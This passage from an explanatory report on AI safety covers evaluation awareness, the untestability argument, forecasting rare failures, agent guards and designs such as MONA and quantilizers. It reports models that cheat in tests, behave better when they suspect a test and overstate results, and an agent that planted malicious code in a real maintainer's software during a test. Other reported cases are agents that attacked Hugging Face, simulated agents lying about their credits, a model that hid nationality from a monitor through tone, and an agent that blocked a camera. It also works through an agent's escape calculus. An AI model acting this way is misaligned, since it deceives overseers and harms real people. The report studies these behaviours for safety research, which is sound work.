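Testing also differs from use because the agent may recognize that it might be in a test, which is called evaluation awareness. In a test by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases (AISI, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026).

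Most tests are easy for a model to recognise. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues collected records of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 in tests and in real conversations, and had a separate instance of the model judge which were tests. It correctly identified between 98.9% and 100% of the records from each of six groups of standard evaluations, and mistook only 5.4% of real conversations for tests. Its reasoning suggested that it relied mostly on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions.

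A model may recognise a test without changing its behaviour. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models in safety evaluations and in similar situations in real use, where an agent on a long task meets a warning, a restriction or an obstacle. All six behaved worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference. Telling it what the test measured improved its score substantially, and telling it a false purpose lowered the score. The gap between tests and use was largest for the models that most often stated a wrong purpose in their reasoning. For example, a model that thinks a test measures persistence might push past a warning that it would otherwise respect.

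A newer model did behave differently when simply told it was being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the pseudonymous researcher peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task with an obvious opportunity to cheat, and it cheated in 34% of runs. When peralice added a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. The same line made almost no difference to its predecessor, Fable 5.1 (57% against 53%). This was a few days' work on one task, chosen because an earlier experiment had suggested that the line would be revealing, and peralice calls the results tentative. Fable 5.2 also cheated far less than other models across a set of similar traps. Outside them, it seemed to exploit weak graders and overstate its results about as much as Claude Opus 5.5 did, so its good record in the traps was a poor guide to its honesty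 elsewhere.

Believing that a situation is a test can also make a model behave worse. In July 2026, during an AISI test of hacking ability, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to plant malicious code in software maintained by a real person unconnected to the test. AISI (2026) reported that the attempt caused no real-world harm. To find out why the model did this, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated the situation in a simulation (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). The model often concluded, for invalid reasons, that its targets were part of the test. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people.

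Järviniemi and colleagues found similar results in models from other companies. They recommend treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even if the model reasoned that the scenario was not real. An evaluator who dismissed it could miss a model that will reason the same way and behave badly after release.

These results make it difficult to correct a test score for evaluation awareness. The score may be too good, as it probably was for Fable 5.2, or too bad, as it was for Hsu and Arnesen's six models. To find out which, a developer has to compare the model's behaviour in tests with its behaviour in use, which cannot be observed before release.

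### The argument that some agents can't be tested

For an agent that is capable enough, the problem may have no solution. Cohen, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, argue that tests are unlikely to uncover a dangerous tendency in a sufficiently capable long-term planning agent. CHAI's *Regulating Advanced Artificial Agents* (2024), from the Berkeley centre where Michael Cohen worked, puts the difficulty as a question: how can anyone find out whether a system would try to bypass human control without giving it the chance to do so? Together with Cohen's explanation in an interview with the Center for AI Policy, the argument has five premises:

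1. The agent could escape human control if it had a real opportunity.
2. Nobody can tell from its design whether it would take one.
3. A test that offers a real opportunity is dangerous, because the agent might succeed.
4. If the opportunity is fake, a sufficiently capable agent will realise this.
5. An agent that knows it is being tested has reason to behave well, whatever it intends to do later.

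If all five hold, a test of whether the agent would escape is either dangerous or uninformative.

This argument applies only to agents that can escape, which would have to be more powerful than today's. People at OpenAI and Hugging Face could still stop the agents that attacked Hugging Face, so giving similar agents an opportunity to misbehave is risky but not catastrophic, and developers have learned a lot from what these agents did. In principle, a developer could measure an agent's ability first and test its intentions only while it is clearly too weak to escape. This works only if the agent doesn't hide its ability, and nobody knows how much ability an agent would need to escape.

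Cohen accepts that some long-term planning agents would be safe, and even "magnificent", but he argues that nobody knows how to build or recognise a safe one. Better theory could change this, and he would then relax the restrictions he proposes.

The larger a real opportunity to misbehave, the more dangerous it is to give to an agent. A developer can let an agent steal $200 or reach one isolated computer, and if the agent does so, the developer learns something about it with little harm done. But an agent seeking lasting control has good reason to pass up a small gain if taking it would get the agent switched off. Small opportunities are therefore better at exposing impulsive agents than patient ones. The incidents at AISI and OpenAI also show that a test can affect real people even when its designers meant to contain it.

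The claim about fake opportunities is the most disputed. Interviewer Jakub Kraus suggested putting the agent in a convincing simulation. Cohen replied that this might work for a while, until one agent recognised the simulation. By then, researchers could have years of papers showing that the technique worked on the most advanced agents, but those results would not be relevant to an agent that recognises the test.

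However, the agent also has to be confident. Suppose it thinks there is a probability *q* that an opportunity is real. It gains 100 units by escaping if it is real and loses 10 if it turns out to be a test. Trying is worthwhile if

100q > 10(1 − q)

which holds when *q* is above about 9%. The testers don't have to convince this agent, only to leave it with some hope. If being caught costs 1,000 units, though, the threshold rises to 91%, and the fake has to be extremely good. An agent that can wait for a better opportunity will be harder still to tempt.

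Evaluators also need to know whether the agent can tell tests from real use, not just how often it suspects a test. A model that suspected a test in 96% of evaluations and 96% of real tasks would have no basis for behaving differently in the two. Williams and colleagues came close to equal rates with tests made from real conversations. GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of these tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of the real conversations. But copying an ordinary chat is much easier than faking a believable opportunity to take over a data centre, and GPT-5.2 is very unlike the agent in Cohen's argument.

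The last premise, that an agent will behave well once it recognises a test, holds only if the agent cares about what happens after the test. Many current models evidently don't plan this way, since they cheat in tests they could easily recognise. Fable 5.2's drop from 34% to 7% fits the premise, but a model might also cheat less because it takes the added line as a hint that cheating is unwanted. So the premise isn't true of agents in general today, but it may become true as they improve.

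Failing a test is informative even if dangerous agents can often recognise the test. Suppose an agent initially has an estimated 10% chance of being dangerous, and safe agents always pass. If dangerous agents fail 90% of the time, a pass lowers that chance to about 1%. If they usually recognise the test and fail only 5% of the time, a pass lowers it only to 9.5%. In both cases, a failure would prove that the agent is dangerous. Testers should therefore act on every failure, and give passes less weight as agents become better at recognising tests.

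Cohen and colleagues conclude that developers should not be allowed to build sufficiently capable long-term planning agents. Their argument supports this only for agents that could escape, and it does not undermine most other uses of testing. A developer can still learn how often an agent makes mistakes, overspends or ignores instructions, if the agent has no reason to hide this.

### Forecasting rare failures

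A pass-or-fail test does not measure how likely a model is to comply with a dangerous request. If the model refuses, the tester records a pass, even if the model would have complied once in 10,000 attempts. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measured this likelihood, the "elicitation probability", for each request in a small test. They then used the highest probabilities to forecast how the model would behave across many more requests.

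Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one request in *n* exceeds. Their forecast relies on a pattern from the statistics of extreme values, which one can write as

ln(1/Q(n)) ≈ C · n⁻ᵏ

with C and *k* estimated from the ten riskiest requests in the test. Suppose that Q is one in 100 million for *n* = 100 and one in 10,000 for *n* = 1,000. The number of zeros has halved, from eight to four. It will halve again with each further tenfold increase, so Q will be one in 100 for 10,000 requests and one in ten for 100,000. A tester who tried each of the 1,000 requests once would almost certainly have seen no failures.

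Jones and colleagues tried this on two Claude models and their base models, using requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. From samples of 100 to 1,000 requests, they forecast how risky the worst request would be among up to 90,000. Across all settings, 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. In a larger set of misuse forecasts, which used 900 requests to predict the worst of 90,000, 86% were within a factor of ten, which is imprecise but much better than no warning.

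The method solves the problem of scale but assumes that the test requests resemble the ones people will send later. It is also easier to use on short answers than on agents. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word, so researchers can calculate the chance of a particular harmful sentence even if it is too unlikely to appear in testing. But an agent could reach a given harmful result through countless sequences of actions, and researchers cannot add up all their probabilities.

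### Tests made from real use

Williams and colleagues make testing more like real use by building the test from real conversations. They take recent exchanges between users and an older model, remove the older model's last reply and have the new model write a replacement. They count how often the replacements contain each kind of misbehaviour to forecast how often it will occur after release, then count again after release to check the forecast.

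OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) applied simulated deployment to about 1.3 million conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series. For types of forbidden content whose rate changed by at least half, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of 13 cases. OpenAI's usual test, a set of prompts chosen because they had caused trouble before, got seven right. The simulation's median error was a factor of 1.5.

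Some errors were much larger. GPT-5.4 sometimes used a web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the true figure was 35.2. Most of this gap seems to have come from differences between the simulation software and the real product, which engineers can fix. Across all 20 kinds of misbehaviour, the forecasts for GPT-5.4 were on average no better than assuming that the rates would stay the same as GPT-5.2's. Many of the rates did change little, and the simulation had a fixed bias that mainly affected the forecasts for those.

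Agents are harder to simulate because they act on other systems. An untested agent that replayed an old task with real tools could delete real files. Williams and colleagues had a second model simulate the tools' responses, and tested this method on about 120,000 coding runs by OpenAI staff. A third model had to tell the simulated runs from the real ones, and at first it failed only 11.6% of the time. After the researchers gave the simulator the original record, a copy of the code, examples of past responses and read-only access to some services, the third model failed 49.5% of the time, about as often as it would by guessing.

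This method can't measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. A failure that happens once in ten million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of one million. Old conversations also can't contain the new things people will try with a more capable model.

Another approach is to make failures easier to predict, even if the agent becomes less capable. Lexin Zhou, José Hernández-Orallo and colleagues argued in *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) that predictability should take priority over performance. Suppose one agent completes 95% of its jobs and fails at random on the rest. Another completes only 85%, but a separate model trained on its past results can predict 14 of the 15 failures in every hundred jobs, with no false alarms. If a company gives those 14 jobs to people, the second agent will fail on one of the remaining 86, or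 about 1.2%, compared with 5% for the first. Because the predictor learns from past failures, it is least useful for new kinds of failure.

### Fifteen days in a simulated town

Longer tests with many agents can reveal some failures that short tests of a single agent miss. *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) ran five simulated towns of ten agents each for 15 days. Four towns each used a different model, and the fifth mixed all four. The agents had more than 120 tools, lasting memories, and access to real news and weather. They needed energy to survive, could pass laws by a 70% vote, and were clearly told not to steal, attack one another or set fire to buildings.

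| Model | Agents alive after 15 days, own town | Rule-breaking actions, own town | Rule-breaking actions, mixed town |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 of 10 | 0% | 0.04% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 of 10 | 5.3% | 4.2% |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 of 10 | 0.4% | 0.5% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 of 10 | 4.6% | 0.4% |

Three agents survived in the mixed town. The Grok agents, which had wiped themselves out within four days in their own town, broke the rules about a tenth as often in the mixed one. Akkil and colleagues conclude that an agent's good behaviour depends partly on the agents around it, so evaluators should test it among a realistic mix of agents. The Grok result is the best evidence for this, since the small rise in rule-breaking for Claude comes from three actions by a single agent.

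The results also depended on what the researchers counted. GPT-5-mini's agents rarely broke a rule, but they failed to coordinate and all died. The Claude town had no crimes, but it had the most confirmed deception. In 18 cases, an agent begged others for credits and claimed to have none when the town's records showed that it had some. An AI classifier had first flagged the suspicious statements, and it was often wrong. In the mixed town, the researchers could confirm only 12 of its 28 flags, partly because it had treated true reports of theft as lies.

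Akkil and colleagues report that the towns had clearly diverged within the first week, and suggest that early behaviour could predict how a long deployment will end, but they did not test this on new towns. The Grok town collapsed before the week was over, leaving no later outcome to predict. In the mixed town, crime rose quickly and then levelled off, so extending the early trend would have greatly overestimated later crime. The researchers ran each town several times and found the same general pattern, but their detailed figures come from one run of each, with cheaper models than the companies' best.

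### Predicting how a run will end

Some researchers have trained models to make this kind of forecast for individual runs. *JANUS* (Xiong, Hao and colleagues, 2026) describes a guard, a model that watches an agent and can stop it before it does harm. Most guards judge only what the agent has done so far, but this one writes a short prediction of what will happen next and uses it to decide whether the run is safe.

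In one example, an agent sets up graphics software that depends on a particular driver. Later, for a different job, it plans to update the driver. The update looks harmless by itself but would break the graphics setup. A guard that connects the two steps can stop the update.

Xiong and colleagues trained the guard on 75,180 partial runs from simulated tasks. Some involved harmful requests or malicious text hidden in files, and in others the agent made its own mistakes. Training rewarded both predictions that matched what happened next and predictions that helped the guard reach the right verdict. Across four sets of safety tests, unsafe outcomes occurred in 7.1% of cases with the guard, compared with an average of 23.0% with six other defences and 39.7% with none.

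On three of these sets, they also limited the guard to the first part of each run:

| Part of the run the guard could see | Unsafe outcomes |
|---|---|
| No guard | 43.2% |
| First quarter | 28.0% |
| First half | 17.5% |
| First three quarters | 12.1% |
| Whole run | 7.2% |

The first quarter of a run therefore contained some useful warning, but most of the benefit came later. The predictions also helped, since the rate for the whole run rose from 7.2% to 12.3% without them. When the researchers gave the guard a summary of what actually happened next, the rate fell to 5.2%, so better forecasts would bring only a modest further gain on these tests.

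A guard like this could supplement testing before release, since it assesses the agent's actual situation, whether or not anyone foresaw it. But it learned from simulated runs labelled by another AI model, and none of the tests involved an agent that was trying to look harmless to the guard. Stopping more runs also blocks some legitimate work. With one training setting, the rate of unsafe outcomes fell to 3.4%, but the agent completed only 46% of its legitimate tasks in one of the test sets, down from 68%.

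## Designs that limit scope, horizon or optimization

If tests can't establish that a broad-scope planner is safe, its developer can limit the actions it considers, stop rewarding it for planning far ahead, or keep it from always taking the highest-scoring option. Each change gives up some of the performance that made people want an agent.

### Narrow services

Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) argues that very capable AI need not be a single agent. Drexler expected a growing collection of services, each doing a bounded task with bounded time and resources. One service might design molecules, another check them for toxicity, and others develop new services. Together they could do what people want from a superintelligent agent, but no single system would plan across all of them.

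The assistant that was getting a woman to the airport could work this way, with one service finding routes, another comparing hotels and a third drafting messages. She decides what to book and what to send. The route service can't tell her employer that she is ill, however badly its goal is written, because it can't send messages. This arrangement takes more of her time, and she may miss a good plan that combines all three services.

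The usual objection is that agents will outcompete tools, as the writer Gwern Branwen argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016). Customers prefer a system that books a hotel to one that only lists hotels, and a trader who approves every order by hand will lose to one whose software trades without waiting for approval. Branwen also argued that agents become more intelligent than tools, because a system that chooses which data to collect and which calculations to run learns faster than one that doesn't make those choices.

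Later events mostly support him, because developers soon turned language models into agents. But narrow systems have remained competitive on clearly defined tasks. AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, would gain little from access to unrelated tools such as email.

A bounded task also doesn't guarantee a bounded scope. Each of the OpenAI agents on ExploitGym had a single task, and hundreds of them still attacked Hugging Face, because nothing effectively limited the means they could use. Separate services can also form a planning agent together, for example if one proposes plans, another predicts their results, a third picks the best and a fourth carries it out. The developer then has to limit what the combination can do, which is harder than limiting each part.

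### Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio and colleagues want to keep the breadth and remove the agency. Their *Scientist AI*, which they proposed in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), would estimate how likely statements are to be true and leave the decisions to others. They hoped it would help with research, including research on building smarter AI safely, and would check the actions of other AI systems. Bengio launched a non-profit organisation, LawZero, in Montreal in June 2025 to build it, with $40 million from philanthropic backers, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*

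*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest account of the design, starting with the training data. If an engineer writes on a blog that a bridge is safe, an ordinary language model learns to produce similar sentences. For the Scientist AI, software first rewrites the sentence as a record that this engineer made this claim on this date. Only measurements, completed computations, proofs and similar items enter the data as facts.

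The predictor then learns to explain the records. One possible explanation of the engineer's claim, which the design forces the predictor to consider, is that the bridge is safe. Another might be that the builder paid him. Because the predictor weighs such explanations, people can ask it how likely the bridge is to be safe, not just what an engineer would write about it. The predictor also treats text in which people express goals as evidence about those people, which should make it less likely to adopt the goals itself.

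The last requirement, *consequence invariance*, is that training must not reward or select a predictor for what happens after people use its answers. A developer might release two versions of a predictor and keep the one whose forecasts come true more often. If one version's forecast of a bank failure caused a run on the bank, the forecast could come true as a result. By favoring that version, the developer would unintentionally be selecting for influence. Bengio and colleagues avoid this by training on a fixed set of data. Later events can enter the data for a future predictor, but only as ordinary records.

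A separate program checks each answer before release. It uses the predictor to estimate how much the answer would raise the probability of a specified harm, compared with giving no answer, and withholds the answer if the increase is above a threshold.

Critics say a predictor could acquire goals anyway. A network that becomes good enough at predicting planners might contain something that plans, and accuracy is itself a goal that more computers would serve. Bengio and colleagues reply with a bound:

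P(training produces a dangerous predictor) ≤ C · R

A predictor counts as dangerous here if it would push the risk of the harm above a set level despite the release check. *R* is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group when all possible predictors are grouped, before training, by their score on the training objective. *C* is the largest factor by which training can multiply this share. They argue that *R* is tiny because serious harm would require many false reassurances that fit together, and that *C* is modest because training does not reward such a pattern.

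Rarity alone would be little reassurance, because accurate predictors are also extremely rare among random networks, and training still produces them. The bound accounts for this by comparing only predictors that score equally well, but it then depends heavily on C. If R were one in a trillion, a C of one million would limit the risk to at most one in a million, but a C of one trillion would raise the bound to 1, which rules out nothing. Nobody has measured R or C, and the theorem assumes that C is limited. The critics worry about an accidental link between planning ability and accuracy, which would make C larger.

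The bound also leaves out misuse, honest mistakes, interactions between several predictors, and agents built on top of the predictor. The last matters most for the dispute over tools and agents, because a good predictor can serve as an agent's world model. Adding a scoring rule and a few lines of code to pick the best action turns the predictor into an agent, and an honest predictor would make a better one. *Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* makes a related objection, that the proposal doesn't adequately address the consequences of success.

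LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) says there is no trade-off between accuracy and safety. That may be true of the predictor, but the trade-off Branwen described, between a system that predicts and one that acts, remains. The predictor's most promising use may therefore be as a guard for other companies' agents, where customers want a system that only gives probabilities. The case is theoretical for now. LawZero has published experiments on existing open models, such as tests of whether they can detect disturbances to their own internal activity, but has not announced a trained Scientist AI.

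### Short-sighted training with far-sighted approval

A developer who does want an agent can shorten its horizon. Ordinary reinforcement learning gives an action credit for the rewards that come after it, so an agent can learn to spend ten steps setting up a trick that pays off on the eleventh. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, remove that credit. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". With *r* for the reward at each step and *A* for the overseer's approval, the two methods train an agent to maximise

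Ordinary: rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

MONA: rₜ + Aₜ

The approval is an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later, made without seeing its results. The agent can therefore still learn long plans, but only those whose steps look sensible to the overseer.

In the earlier example of the second factory, the later payments would not count in the agent's training. Taking the factory would bring a net reward only if the overseer's approval was worth more than the 10 units it cost.

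Farquhar and colleagues prove that the training objective gives the agent no incentive to control any state or reward after the current step. The agent still has an incentive to control the approval itself, for instance by making a bad action look good. They compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning, using the same rewards for both, in three settings designed to encourage cheating over several steps.

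In one MONA experiment, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash first wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. With ordinary training, it learned to write correct but very easy tests. With MONA, it earned less reward, but its code did better on good tests that it never saw.

In another experiment, the model rewrote a loan application to leave out the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan from the rewritten version. Farquhar and colleagues had made up the data so that nationality always predicted the "right" decision, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model trained in the ordinary way avoided the penalty but scored higher than should have been possible without knowing the nationality. It had learned to signal nationality through tone, describing the same finances more doubtfully for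 an English applicant than for a Welsh one. The model trained with MONA scored about as well as anyone could without that information.

The last setting is a small grid on which an agent should push one box into a hole. A camera ends the game when it sees a box go in, so an agent that blocks the camera can score twice. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports rates from data that Farquhar's group released for a neural-network version. The agent cheated in 91.5% of games with ordinary training but in none with MONA, where it did what the designers wanted in 99.9% of games.

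That result used perfect approval, calculated from a policy known to be good. Heath replaced it with approval from a trained classifier, which is closer to what a developer would have. The best version still never cheated, but it did the intended task only 11.9% of the time. His runs had at most 3,072 training steps, against about a million in the original, so much of the shortfall may come from too little training.

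Approval must not depend on results. When Farquhar and colleagues based it on what a frozen copy of the model went on to decide about the loan, the model again covertly encoded the applicant's nationality. This rules out the easiest way to automate approval. MONA does not prevent cheating within a single step, such as writing code that contains the expected answers. Developers have to make the steps small enough for an overseer to judge, and nobody knows how small that is for an agent much more capable than its overseer. MONA also does not remove goals that a model picked up elsewhere in its training.

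The lost performance is hardest to avoid where agents are most impressive. AlphaGo's 37th move against Lee Sedol looked like a mistake to experts, so an overseer would probably not have approved it. MONA discourages both terrible plans and brilliant ones that people can't follow. Farquhar and colleagues advised against using it on the systems of early 2025, because those systems could do only limited damage and monitoring was cheaper. That advice seems less sound after the incidents of 2026. An overseer judging each step might well have rejected the website break-out that OpenAI's training rewarded.

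### Choosing a good plan instead of the best

A designer can also weaken the agent's search without limiting its scope or horizon. Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed the *quantilizer* in a paper she presented in 2016. It needs a trusted probability distribution over actions, such as how likely a competent person is to take each one. The quantilizer ranks the actions by expected score, keeps the best fraction *q* and picks one of those at random, in proportion to the trusted probabilities.

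With γ(a) now standing for the trusted probability of action *a*, the quantilizer can take the action with a probability of at most γ(a)/q. If c(a) is the harm the action does, and harm is never negative, then

expected harm = Σ Q(a) · c(a) ≤ (1/q) · Σ γ(a) · c(a)

where Q(a) is the quantilizer's probability. At q = 0.01, as MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains, the expected harm is at most 100 times that of the trusted distribution. If a person would cause a disaster one time in a million, the quantilizer will cause one at most one time in 10,000. Nobody has to know what the disaster is. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares this to taking an apple at random from a large heap with a single rotten one in it. A maximiser might search the whole heap and come out with the rotten one.

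A quantilizer's results depend heavily on the trusted distribution, as the bus budget shows. Suppose the town's past officials spent between £4 million and £7 million of the £10 million on running the buses, with every amount in that range equally likely. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 would spend between £6.7 million and £7 million, and the true value of the service would be about 3.07, close to the maximum of 3.22. But if the distribution treats every split of the money as equally likely, the true value under a quantilizer with q = 0.01 averages about −1.0, because the distribution no longer reflects that sensible officials always left something for maintenance.

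Long tasks weaken the bound. If an agent quantilizes three decisions in a row at q = 0.01, a particular combination of actions can become up to 100³, or a million, times more likely than under the trusted distribution. A one-in-a-million combination could then become a near certainty. Quantilizing whole plans instead of single steps can avoid this. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* gives a reasonably fast method for repeated decisions in small, fully specified worlds, which are far simpler than the economy an agent might act in.

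Carey (2019), in *How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?*, found that the guarantee also requires a limit on how far the score can underrate an action. Without that limit, only plain imitation keeps a guarantee. A few of the trusted actions may do enormous good that the score doesn't record. They can make the trusted distribution look harmless on average even if many other actions in it do damage, and the quantilizer may discard the good ones and keep the rest.

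Carey then trained quantilizers on people's play in three simulated games. In all three, they beat an agent that simply maximised the flawed score, so the method did help against gaming it. They did clearly better than plain imitation in one game, at q = 0.01, and somewhat worse in the other two. The theoretical guarantee was a poor guide to where the method would help, since the quantilizers did best in a game where there was no guarantee and only moderately well in the one where there was.

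Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) rejects limiting optimization as a practical measure because an agent that optimizes less hard is worse at everything, harmful or not. It prefers a shorter planning horizon, which does not reduce performance on short tasks.

### Why staying close to an imitator may not be enough

Developers of chat models already limit optimization. During reinforcement learning, they commonly penalise the model for moving away from a base model trained to imitate human text, with the distance measured by KL divergence. Quantilizers are closely related, because a quantilizer stays within a KL divergence of ln(1/q) from its base distribution, which is about 4.6 at q = 0.01.

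The problem is that the base model only approximates the people it imitates. Suppose an imitator is trained on 1,000 decisions by an administrator who would never wipe the company's disks. Those decisions don't rule out wiping the disks, and a standard rule for estimating probabilities gives it a chance of 1 in 1,002. An agent that is certain to wipe them has a KL divergence of ln 1,002, or about 6.9, from the imitator, but an infinite divergence from the administrator. Training on a million decisions would raise the 6.9 only to 13.8.

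Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, prove a much more general result for an idealised imitator that considers every computable explanation of what it has seen. One explanation is that people behave normally until some event that has never happened before, and from then on do whatever earns the most reward. This sounds absurd, but it takes only a short program to describe and no past data can refute it, so the imitator has to give it some weight. An agent can wait for such an event and then act on that explanation at little cost. In bits, the KL divergence it needs is at most

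d + K(U) + K(E) + K(v)

where K is the length of the shortest program that describes something, U is the agent's goal, E is the new event, *v* is a technical quantity related to how much reward the agent is after, and *d* is a small constant. The amount of training data doesn't appear. More data helps only by using up the simple events that have never happened, and the proof shows that this goes extremely slowly.

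Cohen and colleagues looked for the same effect in a real model. They had Mixtral, an open language model, play both a teacher and a student, and trained the teacher to get replies with a positive tone, within a fixed KL budget for each conversation. The teacher learned to say nothing, because an empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward. Once the conversation had gone quiet, staying quiet used little more of the budget. A budget of 10 allows behaviour that the base model would show in about one in 22,000 conversations, and the researchers doubt that even one in 22,000 real teachers falls silent in this way. GPT-3.5, acting as judge, preferred the base model to the teacher trained with a budget of 10 in 85% of comparisons, and to the one trained with a budget of 20 in 89%.

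The silence seen in the experiment is far less serious than a catastrophe, and the experiment didn't test one link in the theoretical argument, that plans which earn nearly the maximum reward are simple to describe. But it shows that a model can use up all its allowed divergence at the start of a task by switching to behaviour that no person would show. Developers who look only at the average divergence per word could miss this, because the average falls as the conversation gets longer.

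### Agents that assume the worst

Cohen and colleagues suggest a different imitator, which asks for help when it isn't sure. It keeps a set of models of the person it imitates, all of them plausible given the evidence, and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them gives it. Suppose three models of a customer-service worker remain plausible:

| Action | Model A | Model B | Model C | Cautious imitator |
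|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give a refund | 60% | 50% | 70% | 50% |
| Pass to a manager | 40% | 45% | 30% | 30% |
| Delete the account | 0% | 5% | 0% | 0% |
| Ask for help | – | – | – | 20% |

The lowest figures add up to 80%, and the imitator asks a person in the remaining 20% of cases. An ordinary imitator that averaged the three models would delete the account 1.7% of the time, and an agent optimized for a high score could exploit that probability. If the set contains a correct model of the worker, an agent that stays close to the cautious imitator is at least as close to the worker.

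*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (2021) proves that the correct model stays in the set with probability at least 1 − α/w, where *w* is its initial weight and α is the threshold for keeping a model. With a weight of one in a million and a threshold of one in 100 million, that probability is at least 99%. A lower threshold is safer but keeps more models in the set, and the more their predictions differ, the more often the imitator has to ask for help. These requests become rare in the long run. But the whole guarantee depends on having a correct model in the set from the start, and nobody has found a computationally practical way to approximate this imitator with a neural network.

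Michael Cohen and Marcus Hutter's *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020) had earlier applied the same caution to an agent's beliefs about the world. Suppose an agent gives a 90% chance to a world in which a new action earns 0.9, and a 10% chance to one in which it earns nothing. A familiar action earns 0.6 in both. An ordinary agent takes the new action because it earns 0.81 on average. A pessimistic agent that takes both worlds seriously compares the worst outcome of each action, 0 and 0.6, and chooses the familiar one. It can also hand a decision to a human mentor.

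"Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism" (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) proves that a sufficiently pessimistic agent will, with high probability, avoid causing any kind of event that has never happened before, even if nobody thought to specify it. In the long run, the agent also does at least as well as the mentor it can defer to. The proof assumes unlimited computing power and that the true world is among those the agent considers. Such an agent would also be of limited use for tasks that have never been done before.

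### Penalties on side effects

Another approach leaves the search at full strength but changes what it looks for. Alexander Turner, whose theorems about power-seeking came up earlier, worked on this with colleagues and covers it in his doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022). Their method, *attainable utility preservation*, gives the agent some extra goals, which can be random, and penalises any action that changes how well it could pursue them:

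score = R(s, a) − λ · average of |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, nothing)|

R is the reward for the task, Qᵢ is how well the agent could achieve extra goal *i* after the action or after doing nothing, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty counts gains as well as losses, so it applies both to breaking a vase, which makes some goals unattainable, and to taking over a second factory, which makes many goals easier. The designer doesn't have to list these side effects individually.

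Turner and colleagues tested this in small grid worlds and then in SafeLife, a more complicated game with patterns that grow and are easily damaged. One randomly generated extra goal was enough to prevent many side effects, with a modest loss in performance. But a high λ makes an agent do nothing, and a low one lets it do damage when the reward is large enough. Stuart Armstrong also found that an agent may be able to get around the penalty by building a second agent that doesn't have it, while its own ability to pursue the extra goals hardly changes.

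People also do a lot of good through side effects and by gaining abilities. An agent that runs a company is supposed to change what the company can do, so someone would have to specify a baseline for it other than doing nothing.

### What developers have tried on language models

| Design | Furthest trial |
|---|---|
| Staying close to a base model | Common practice in training chat models |
| MONA | Gemini 1.5 Flash, on tasks of two steps |
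| Quantilizers | Three simulated games |
| Side-effect penalties | Grid worlds and SafeLife |
| Pessimistic agents and imitators | Mathematical proofs |
| Scientist AI | Mathematical proofs under stated assumptions |

The table's assessment of quantilizers is a little too harsh. Best-of-*n*, which Gao and colleagues used on language models, has nearly the same property as a quantilizer, although *Quantilization*, a reference page, describes quantilizers as more a theoretical tool than something one could build. Best-of-*n* can make an answer at most *n* times as likely as it was under the original model, so best-of-100 has the same factor of 100 as a quantilizer with q = 0.01. However, it doesn't provide a good reason to trust the original model.

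Something like a side-effect penalty also exists for language models, although it only controls effects that people have named in advance. When models repeatedly rewrote tweets to get more engagement, the tweets grew more toxic in 50% to 80% of runs. *LCO* (2026) reports that adding constraints substantially reduced this for every model tested, including GPT-4, with little loss of engagement. The constraints are useful for toxicity, which a program can measure, but they wouldn't have stopped an agent from doing damage that nobody had thought to constrain.

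No one has tested any of the more protective designs on an agent that works for hours with real tools, the setting in which the failures of 2026 occurred. Such a test is technically possible for MONA today. However, the company that ran it would probably get an agent that scored lower than its competitors' on every published benchmark, and would have to explain to customers that a safety feature caused the lower scores. A company has little commercial reason to run the test unless its competitors face the same limits.

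## Oversight before deployment

Until one of the safer designs has been shown to work on real tasks, companies will keep selling agents that could do harm, and someone has to decide whether to release each one and on what terms. Operators of nuclear plants and oil platforms have faced similar decisions for decades. Much of their method applies to AI agents, including working out what could go wrong before asking how well the system performs.

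### From permitted use to tolerable risk

Suppose a company with 500 hotels wants an agent at each one to buy supplies and arrange repairs. Each agent would work for up to four weeks at a time, with a payment card and internet access.

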